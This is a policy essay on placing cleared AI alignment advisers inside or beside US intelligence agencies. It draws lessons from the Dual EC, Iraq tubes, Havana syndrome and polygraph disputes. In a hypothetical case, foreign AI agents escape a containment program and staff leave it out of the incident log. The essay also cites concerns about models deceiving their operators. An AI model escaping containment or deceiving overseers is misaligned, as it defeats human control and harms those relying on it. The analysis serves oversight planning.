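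NIST's director also asked for an outside review, which took about five months. According to a talk by Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, NIST's standing advisory committee received the request in February 2014, recruited a panel of experts in April, had their individual reports in June and published its recommendations in July. One of the experts was Bart Preneel, a Belgian professor who could hardly have joined a body whose members needed American clearances.

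*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, describes procedural weaknesses that let the method into NIST's standards despite earlier concerns. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) summarises the experts' reports as finding that NIST had too little expertise of its own in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much. *Dual EC* (2015), a history by independent researchers, is harsher and describes the NSA as having control over NIST. The experts wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers and work more closely with universities and companies. NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes and investments in response, though the law still requires it to consult the NSA.

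Nobody has published the multiplier, so the evidence that the NSA had it remains circumstantial. Michael Wertheimer, who ran the agency's research, wrote in 2015 that the NSA's failure to drop support for the method after 2007 was regrettable, but he did not admit to a back door.

Open publication worked well for finding the weakness, because people whom no agency had chosen did the work at no cost to the government. CAISI's model assessments lost that kind of scrutiny when officials halted their publication in 2026. But open publication did not get the weakness fixed. NIST's staff knew of the problem and kept deferring to an agency that had many more cryptographers and might have had a reason to want the weakness there.

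### Aluminium tubes for Iraq

In early 2001, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of a very hard aluminium alloy from Hong Kong. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin very fast to enrich uranium for bombs. If they were right, Iraq was restarting its nuclear weapons programme.

The people best able to judge were centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. They held clearances and saw the intelligence. By the spring of 2001 they had concluded that the tubes were poorly suited to a centrifuge because they were too narrow and too thick-walled. They had also concluded that the tubes matched the bodies of an artillery rocket Iraq already made.

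The CIA had expert support too, from Army intelligence analysts who specialised in conventional weapons and thought the tubes an unlikely choice for rockets. The CIA also had contractors spin some of the tubes to see whether they would survive, without involving the Energy Department's specialists.

The agencies set out the disagreement in a classified National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002, which they wrote in about three weeks because Congress wanted it before voting on war. Most of them called the tubes compelling evidence that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. Beside this judgement, the Energy Department objected in a single sentence that also agreed the programme was being revived, which made its objection look like a minor dispute about parts. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the claim about the tubes and the conclusion that Iraq was reviving the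 programme.

Members of Congress who read the classified estimate could therefore find the dissent. The public version said only that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, and did not reveal that they included the government's own centrifuge experts. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, administration officials played down the dissent when making the case for war. A dissent could also get lost as analysts wrote new papers. Some later reports, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's weapons declaration, omitted the State Department's separate doubts about a supposed Iraqi uranium purchase in Africa.

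Outsiders were able to check the claim before the war. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency examined the tubes in Iraq, and their director told the UN Security Council in January 2003 that the tubes appeared to be for rockets. The United States invaded in March. The administration declassified the estimate's main judgements, including the dissents, in July.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation, published a year later, concluded that the evidence available before the war had pointed to rockets. In the excerpts reprinted by OnTheIssues, the committee also agreed with the State Department that the intelligence "does not add up to a compelling case for reconstitution" of the nuclear programme. The committee's *Postwar Findings About Iraq’s WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) compared the estimate with what investigators had found in Iraq, and again supported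 the position of the two dissenting departments.

In response, the 2004 law that created the DNI required the director to make sure that analysts consider alternative explanations, which may help with later disputes. But the Energy Department's specialists had reached the right conclusion almost two years before the invasion and had reported it through the proper channels. They lost because the estimate gave the view of most agencies as the main judgement, and few of those agencies knew much about centrifuges.

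### The illness known as Havana syndrome

In late 2016, American diplomats in Cuba began reporting dizziness, severe headaches and other symptoms like those of a head injury. Officials elsewhere later reported similar episodes, which the government calls anomalous health incidents. Many victims believe that Russia attacked them with a device that emits some form of energy.

In 2021, DNI Avril Haines and the CIA's deputy director set up a panel of government and outside experts to find out what might physically cause the symptoms. The panel is the closest recent equivalent to the proposed alignment body. All its members had clearances for compartmented intelligence, and they received more than 1,000 classified documents, according to the panel's report, which ODNI (2023) released with deletions. In her memorandum, Haines promised them "unfettered access" to any data they needed and could lawfully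 see. But the panel's task excluded the question of who was responsible, and its members did not see the intelligence on that question.

The IC Experts Panel on Anomalous Health Incidents concentrated on the cases that were hardest to explain, in which people suddenly heard sound or felt pressure that seemed to come from a particular direction or place. In the summary declassified in February 2022, the panel found that pulsed radio-frequency energy could plausibly explain these cases, and that ultrasound could too, but only from close by. The panel thought stress and suggestion could explain some other cases, but not these.

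The panel used "plausible" to mean that all its members agreed there was at least some credible evidence for each link in a chain, from a device small enough to conceal to the symptoms. A chain of five links can pass this test and still be improbable. The panel also acknowledged that there had been little systematic research on how such signals affect people.

Two other groups studied the question. One, a National Academies committee, concluded in 2020 that many of the most distinctive symptoms were consistent with pulsed radio-frequency energy. Two-thirds of its members had no clearance, and it used little classified material. The panel wrote that none of its differences with the committee came from interpreting the same information differently. Classified documents let the panel examine more cases and more possible devices, but its main finding was broadly the same as the committee's earlier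 one.

JASON, which studied the incidents for the State Department in 2021, disagreed with the panel about electromagnetic signals. Members of the two groups met for four hours in January 2022 and narrowed the dispute to two issues. The government deleted both issues from the released report, so outsiders do not know why the two groups of cleared scientists disagreed about the most important possible cause.

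The agencies assessed responsibility separately. In the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023), five of seven agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, and the other two called it "unlikely", with low confidence. This does not contradict the panel, because a mechanism can be capable of causing such incidents without having caused these. The panel had some influence, since two agencies cited its work when they judged radio-frequency energy a plausible cause.

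Readers of that assessment could not yet see the panel's full report. The James Madison Project, a group that campaigns against government secrecy, had requested it in February 2022 and then sued (Salon, 2023). ODNI released the report on 28 March 2023, four weeks after the assessment, but withheld the name and biography of every panel member, so outsiders could not judge the members' expertise or look for conflicts of interest.

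In January 2025 most agencies still held their earlier view, according to the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025). But one now saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon on a small number of people, and another saw the same chance that a foreign actor had developed one. Both made these judgments with low confidence.

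Tulsi Gabbard withdrew the 2023 and 2025 assessments in June 2026, shortly before she left office as DNI. Her office told the agencies that the analysts had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study, according to *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* (Lillis, 2026). The head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) also said the 2023 assessment had misrepresented his agency's research, according to *NIH chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction of Havana Syndrome assessment* (New India Abroad).

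Some of these criticisms may be right. The NIH had not published its results when the 2023 assessment appeared, so readers could not compare the two. The panel had warned in 2022 that the wish to "reach closure" should not affect the analysis. The charge of suppressing alternatives is harder to accept, at least for the 2025 assessment, because its published summary set out the minority views and listed four ways the majority could be wrong. The CIA's director at the time of the 2023 assessment had expected to find Russia responsible, but changed his mind as his analysts reported their findings.

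At a House hearing in March, other agency heads had supported withdrawing the 2025 assessment. Global News' *‘Havana syndrome’ report doubting foreign role was flawed* called them unanimous, although the CIA's director had deferred to Gabbard. They were answering a congressman's question, and outsiders can learn little about the science from their answers.

Gabbard's memorandum left the expert panel's report in place and gave no date for a new assessment, according to *Much Awaited Memo from Tulsi Gabbard, But No New IC Assessment* (lenbermd, 2026), a newsletter by a campaigner for the victims. *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government task force was still investigating in July and had hired a company that tracks mobile phones. In October, *Havana Syndrome hits the homefront* (Butler, 2026) reported at least six new cases at a military hospital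 near Washington, but no stronger source has confirmed them. The cause is still in dispute ten years after the first reports.

### Screening employees with the polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. Intelligence agencies use it to screen applicants and staff. This practice rests on the claim that the test can pick out spies among thousands of loyal employees.

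Most of the relevant research was open, so the National Academies could examine the claim in public. Their reviewers found 57 studies good enough to use. *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (National Academies, 2002) says the polygraph distinguishes lies from truth "well above chance" when examiners ask about a known event, such as a theft. Screening, however, involves no particular event, and *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak".

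The reviewers illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary agency of 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. They assumed a fairly accurate test, although they expected real screening to do worse. The agency can decide how suspicious a reaction must be before someone fails:

| How the agency sets the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most of the spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
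| To spare most loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 8 |

To catch most of the spies, the agency must investigate or dismiss some 1,600 loyal employees, and only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. The agency can avoid this only by missing eight spies out of ten. A better examiner cannot do much to help, because loyal employees outnumber spies by 999 to one, so even a small error rate flags far more loyal employees than there are spies.

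The Energy Department had asked for the review, and Congress had required it to take the results into account in new rules. The department first proposed to continue polygraph screening as before. It later cut the number of employees subject to screening from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The CIA and NSA, which had no such obligation, kept screening their staff.

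Their best argument is that people confess during the examination, or behave better because they expect one. The reviewers accepted that this could be useful but noted that it does not make the test accurate. An examiner could get the same confessions with a machine that did nothing, if the employee believed it worked. Agencies have records of what people confessed and which confessions led to spies, but outsiders cannot see most of them. Cleared scientists could check whether those records support the argument, much as the Intelligence Science Board reviewed interrogation in *Educing Information*.

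### Missing, overruled or divided

Outsiders know about these disputes only because of a leak, a lawsuit, congressional investigations and an open scientific review. The four cases cannot show how often secret technical advice fails, because outsiders don't know whether the agencies handled 40 such questions or 4,000. When a cleared expert persuades an analyst to correct a mistake before the report goes out, there is usually no dispute to leak. Some failures also stay secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the public record makes the advice look worse or better than it is.

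| Claim | Cleared experts | When outsiders could check it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can predict Dual_EC_DRBG | Many at the NSA, too few independent ones advising NIST | The method from 2006, the NSA's part only from 2013 | NIST withdrew it in 2014 |
| Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges | Present and overruled | In part from January 2003 | Congress changed the rules for analysis after the war |
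| A foreign power caused the illness | Present and divided | In part from 2022 | The DNI withdrew two assessments in 2026 |
| The polygraph can pick out spies | Not needed for the main finding | From 2002 | The Energy Department cut back, other agencies did not |

A simple shortage of clearances was not the main problem in any of the four disputes. The centrifuge specialists had clearances, and so did the panel that studied the illness. Cleared cryptographers at the NSA could have told NIST where Q came from, but they worked for the agency under suspicion. NIST did not have enough independent cryptographers, cleared or uncleared, who felt able to contradict the NSA.

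The tubes case is still a good argument for giving experts clearances. The Energy Department's specialists could examine the intelligence in 2001 and had the right answer long before inspectors could look at the tubes in Iraq. Without them, the estimate might have contained no technical dissent, and the Senate committee would have had more trouble showing that the agencies should have known better. But the specialists could not make the other agencies answer their objections, or correct officials who left those objections out of public statements.

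The Energy Department's polygraph programme is the clearest case of an agency changing a policy in response to unwelcome advice without a scandal. The review was public, and the law required the department to write a new rule that took it into account. Together, these conditions made the advice hard to set aside, although the department's first proposal showed that they did not guarantee a good response.

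The Havana syndrome dispute may be the closest match for alignment, because the science is unsettled in both. Cleared alignment researchers might split as the panel and JASON did, and officials could then adopt whichever opinion they preferred. If the government also deleted the points the researchers disagreed on, other scientists could not help settle the dispute.

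## Possible placements compared on one case

No prominent proposal exactly matches the body described here, a standing group of cleared alignment researchers who advise the government from inside an intelligence agency, though an obscure or classified one may exist. Several organisations have proposed something similar, but most would house it outside an intelligence agency or call on it only in a crisis.

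### What others have proposed

The closest match is the national AI reserve corps recommended in the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). The government would clear technical experts in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The crises the institute imagines include an alignment failure in which an AI agent escapes its constraints and spreads across networks. But it suggests housing the corps in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST, and the reservists would respond to emergencies rather than spend a month checking whether a secret test works.

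The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest argument for having alignment expertise inside the national security agencies. In CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), Withers, Kim and Chiu argue that misalignment may be more likely in these agencies than in civilian use, because war puts models in situations their training didn't cover and intelligence agencies need models that will deceive adversaries but never their own operators. They recommend hiring staff who understand alignment research and running exercises that assume a model is working against its users. They also recommend clearing outside experts in advance and keeping them on standby through the government's contracts with AI developers. That would be quick, but the experts would work for companies with a stake in what they conclude.

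Other proposals are narrower:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, wants the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to deal with misalignment through the testing programmes they already have.
- The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* would enlarge CAISI, the civilian testing office, and have it coordinate with the intelligence agencies.
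- The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* asks Congress for a part-time reserve of technologists.
- The Frontier Security Institute's *Frontier AI Meets National Security* offers an outside go-between, affiliated with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, for laboratories and federal agencies.

The government has begun setting up its own reserve under President Trump's June memorandum. Small Wars Journal calls the idea "novel and untested". It also reports that cleared AI specialists already work inside the NSA, under an arrangement with Anthropic, to evaluate commercial models and make them more secure. These specialists may be the closest existing equivalent to the proposed body, but their job is mainly security, and people who depend on one developer would be poor judges of its models.

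Congress seems more interested in permanent staff than in outside advice. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as reported in May, has eleven sections on AI. One would expand the functions of the NSA's AI Security Center, but no section heading mentions outside advisers. According to Executive Gov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, the House bill would write the center into law and create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community.

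### An intercepted message

Since nobody has tested the proposed body, an invented case is the easiest way to compare its possible placements. Suppose the NSA intercepts a message between two engineers at a foreign AI laboratory. One tells the other that several AI agents "are no longer in the test environment" and that nobody should put this in the incident log. He also names the open-source program that was supposed to contain them. American companies use the same program. The NSA badly wants to protect its source, so it puts the message in a compartment.

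Advisers could help interpret the message, which might mean that the agents copied themselves to outside computers or just that the staff moved them to another server. The agencies could look for an unexplained bill for rented computers, which would point to the first explanation. The advisers could also work out how an agent might get past the program. American companies would urgently need to know that, and a warning could identify what to fix without mentioning the laboratory or the intercept.

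### At the NSA or the Director's office

A panel at the NSA could probably read the message first, because the agency controls access to its own intercepts. The director would ask the question and receive the answer. He could then warn American companies through the AI Security Center, which the White House memorandum names as the NSA's channel for partnerships with willing companies.

He might not want to, because if other foreign laboratories rely on the same program, the flaw could help the NSA get into their networks. Officials from several agencies settle such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which they decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work. The Senate committee's bill has a section on reviewing AI security flaws under that process. If the officials kept this flaw secret, American companies might wait months for their warning.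 If they disclosed it, the public might see an urgent software update but would probably not learn about the agents.

Advisers at ODNI would have to wait for the NSA to send the message and for someone to admit them to the compartment. They could then compare the message with satellite pictures and CIA reports, some of which an NSA panel might never see. The DNI or a National Intelligence Council officer would ask the question. The advisers would send their answer to the DNI, Jay Clayton, who could put it in the President's Daily Brief.

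Clayton could also warn companies quickly. Trump's announcement of the Super Intelligence Force, which ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) prints in full, assigns the force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. But Clayton also leads AI policy, and a hidden escape abroad would immediately become an argument in the debate over slowing down. The public would hear about the escape only if he or the president chose to disclose it.

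### On the president's intelligence board

The President's Intelligence Advisory Board (PIAB) gives the president outside advice on how well the intelligence agencies perform. It is part of the Executive Office of the President and can have up to 16 members, according to Intelligence Community News' *White House expands intelligence advisory board*. The president could appoint a few alignment researchers to the board and let them work as a panel.

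The board's record is uneven. The Washington Times (2008) summarised a study by Kenneth Absher, Michael Desch and Roman Popadiuk, three former officials, who found that the board had sometimes been central to intelligence policy. Its recommendations included creating the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office. At other times presidents ignored it or used it as "a dumping ground for rewarding political cronies". Jimmy Carter abolished the board in 1977 and Ronald Reagan revived it in 1981, so the three were too optimistic in thinking that presidents had little freedom to abolish or ignore it.

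The board can also exist without members. All its members resigned when the presidency changed hands in January 2009, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Intel Advisory Board Members All Resigned*. In March a White House official expected new appointments within weeks. Later that year it still had none, and its lawyer said it was "kind of running on autopilot", according to the Federation's *White House Intel Advisory Board Has No Members* (2009).

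In February 2025 Trump chose Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman, as the board's chairman (Edwards, 2025, *Trump Names Intelligence Advisory Board Chair, Members*). The White House named eleven other members, among them a former White House chief of staff and a former national security adviser. None is known for work on alignment. The announcement said they would ensure that the agencies advance "the President's America First agenda", an odd task for people who are supposed to give independent advice. The board's ethics filing for 2025 is dated 1 February 2026, so the board apparently still existed then (Office of Government Ethics, 2026, *Annual Questionnaire*). If its membership has not changed, it has room for four more people.

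In the invented case, a PIAB panel would see the message only if an agency sent it or the president demanded it. The president or the chairman would ask the question, and the answer would go straight to the president, by the shortest route of any placement. But the board does not deal with AI companies, so the president would have to tell another agency to warn them. The public would almost certainly learn nothing, because the board rarely releases its findings.

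A panel there would be better suited to finding out a year later why the agencies had misread the message. One of the board's most public investigations looked back in this way at how China had obtained nuclear secrets from the Los Alamos laboratory in the 1990s. It found twenty years of security failures at the Energy Department's laboratories.

### Through the National Academies

The National Academies have convened experts for intelligence agencies before, including a committee that published *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* for the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2005. An alignment group at the Academies could have a few cleared members and many uncleared ones, including foreign nationals.

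A new Academies committee would be formed too late to deal with the message, because the public first gets to comment on its members. Even with a standing group in place, the NSA would probably be reluctant to show an intercept to people it had not chosen. The sponsoring agency could instead leave out the message and ask in general terms how an AI agent might escape the kinds of software that laboratories use to contain it.

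Uncleared researchers could answer that question fully in a published report. American developers and the public would learn about the weakness, though probably months later, but not about the accident. A narrower question would get a more useful answer, but if the agency asked about a particular program, the foreign laboratory might guess why. The group could not help interpret the engineer's message because none of its members would have seen it.

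### In a temporary task force

A DNI could also assemble experts when the message arrives, as James Clapper planned to do after he closed the Intelligence Science Board in 2010. But the Institute for Law & AI found that even the government's faster hiring methods routinely take three to six months. One of these methods excludes people who work for companies, and another allows outside experts but bars them from doing work that an agency's regular employees already do. A reserve of people with clearances would remove much of the delay.

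Whoever convened the task force would choose which members saw the message, ask them the question, receive their answer, and decide whether to warn companies. The task force would dissolve after reporting, so there might be nobody left to interpret a second message three months later. The public would learn something only if the convener had promised a public report at the start.

Even a task force with the director's personal support can have trouble getting information, as in the dispute between the CIA and the group that Tulsi Gabbard set up in 2025. A task force's purpose can also fit the problem poorly. In November 2026 the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to keep "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The Justice Department's force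 works with Clayton's, but the AI in this case is not American, and agents that escaped by themselves might have no bad actor behind them.

### In a civilian office with access to intelligence

The last possibility is to put the body in a civilian agency, with members who hold clearances and may read intelligence under a written agreement. The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI (now CAISSI), is the obvious place for it. The office has voluntary agreements with the leading American developers and, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, reportedly works with the NSA's AI Security Center on evaluations.

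The government has not decided who should evaluate advanced models. OpenAI and others argued in June 2026 that a civilian agency should do it. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies wanted a greater role because of the risks to cybersecurity and national security. An alignment body at Commerce would have to negotiate for access with agencies that may see Commerce as a competitor.

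In the invented case, the NSA would decide whether the agreement covered this message. If the NSA decided that it did, a few members could read the message in a secure room. Either agency could ask them about it, and both could receive the answer. If not, the members would not know the message existed, so they could not ask about it.

Once they had read the intercept, civilian advisers could do more with it than most others. They could ask the testing office to download the program, put an agent inside it and look for a way the agent could get out. If the office found one, it could tell the companies it already works with and publish the fix as ordinary research. The public would learn about the flaw, and the office could show its evidence without mentioning the intercept. The NSA might still object if the timing would make the foreign laboratory suspicious.

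The Energy Department's national laboratories would be a compromise. Horizon notes that they were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, and that the three nuclear weapons laboratories have secure buildings and cleared scientists. The department also has its own intelligence office, so its advisers might depend less on another agency's permission. But the laboratories are used to secrecy, and an alignment group there might publish little more than one at the NSA would.

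### How long the advisers would last

Placing an advisory body in a civilian department does not protect its members from dismissal. The Department of Homeland Security disbanded its Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden had created by executive order and which investigated major computer intrusions. Its members included a Google vice president, company founders and a former NSA cybersecurity chief. In its best-known report, the board concluded that an intrusion into Microsoft's email service "was preventable and should never have occurred". The report led to major changes at the company, according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*.

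In January 2025 the department's acting secretary dismissed all the members with a short memo. They were investigating Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government that had broken into American telephone companies. The memo covered several advisory committees and cited "misuse of resources", so it is not evidence that anyone wanted to stop this investigation, but it had much the same effect. In the invented case, a similar memo could remove every adviser while the agencies were still trying to find out where the agents had gone.

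Creating the body by statute would have helped only a little, because the secretary ended the memberships, not the board's legal existence. A statute would also have to give members fixed terms and limit the reasons for dismissing them. Even then, Congress could still abolish the body. A House committee sent the full chamber an intelligence bill for fiscal year 2026 with a section whose heading refers to abolishing the advisory boards of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, according to the committee's report. The Senate committee's 2027 bill would delete the legal basis of a Climate Security Advisory Council that had already expired.

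### The placements side by side

In the table, D marks an entry that rests mainly on a law, an official document or a reported event, and J marks one that is mainly a judgement. Every entry about outside checking, except the one for the National Academies, assumes that the advice itself is secret.

| Placement | Foreign information | US models | Independence from policy | Outside checking | Durability |
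|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Best for intercepts (J) | Good, while companies cooperate (D) | Limited, because the agency uses the models itself (J) | Poor (J) | A law protects the existing panel but not its members (D) |
| ODNI | Broadest, if other agencies share (J) | None of its own (D) | Weak, because the director leads AI policy (D) | Poor (J) | Weak, since directors closed boards in 2010 and 2025 (D) |
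| PIAB panel | Broad, if the president insists (J) | None of its own (J) | Weak, because the president chooses the members and has given them his agenda (D) | Very poor, because the board rarely publishes (D) | The board has usually survived, but its members leave (D) |
| National Academies | Little (J) | Only by agreement with a company (J) | Strong, because the law bars agencies from controlling a committee (D) | Best, because the Academies must publish a report (D) | The institution lasts, but each project needs a sponsor (J) |
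| Temporary task force | Whatever its convener can obtain (J) | Whatever its convener can obtain (J) | Weak (J) | Poor (J) | Short by design (D) |
| Civilian office | Only what the agreement allows (J) | Good, through agreements with developers (D) | Limited, given the White House's reported halt to publication (D) | Fair, if it can test and publish flaws separately (J) | Weak, since CAISI lost two leaders in 2026 (D) |

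The weight given to each column should depend on the task. Access to foreign information matters most for interpreting the intercepted message, so the National Academies would be nearly useless for that task. But the Academies might be the best choice for deciding whether a common training method makes models deceptive, since the advisers would hardly need foreign intelligence.

Several of the documented entries could also change quickly. A new president could appoint distinguished members to the PIAB, and a new DNI might not run AI policy. The judgements about secrecy are probably more stable, because any intelligence agency will want to protect its sources.

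### The case against an intelligence host

Opponents of placing the body anywhere in the intelligence community can argue that hidden foreign accidents would take up only a minority of the advisers' time. Suppose the body has twelve members who each work 30 days a year, for a total of 360 days. An accident that occupies four of them for ten days would take 40 days, so even three in a year, which seems a lot, would take only a third of the body's time. Most of the rest would go to questions about tests, training methods and American models. Intercepts would help little with those questions, and working in secret would hinder the members a great deal.

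An intelligence host may also be bad at the most useful response to the accident itself, which is to tell people about the flaw. In the invented case, American companies need to fix a program, and they will fix it sooner if more people know what is wrong with it. The NSA has reasons to keep both the flaw and its source secret. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Someone with that view might treat the foreign laboratory's trouble mainly as a chance to get further ahead.

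A cleared body could also harm public debate. Officials could tell Congress that independent experts had examined a risk, without revealing that the experts were alarmed. The experts could not correct them in public, whereas if they had stayed outside, they could at least have argued from what they knew. If a government recruited a dozen of the field's most respected critics, the credibility it gained from their silence might therefore be more useful to it than their advice.

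Defenders of an intelligence host can answer that officials will act on the message even if nobody present understands it. Those officials might mistake a routine move between servers for an escape. More dangerously, they might mistake traffic from escaped AI agents on American networks for a deliberate attack by a foreign government. Researchers who had not read the message could not correct either mistake. The Energy Department's specialists could object early to the CIA's claim about Iraq's aluminium tubes only because they had seen the intelligence.

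This answer is strong for hidden accidents, where a wrong guess could start a conflict, but it does not address the objection about the other two-thirds of the body's work. It is also a better argument for giving some alignment researchers a right to read such messages than for any particular employer. A civilian body could ask for that right in advance, through an agreement requiring the NSA to show the body's members every report of a possible loss of control.

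Enforcement would be difficult. If the NSA withheld a report, the civilian members could not know, whereas researchers who worked with the agency's analysts every week might hear that something was wrong. The staff of the congressional intelligence committees, or someone else with access to both sides, would have to compare what the agency collected with what it shared.
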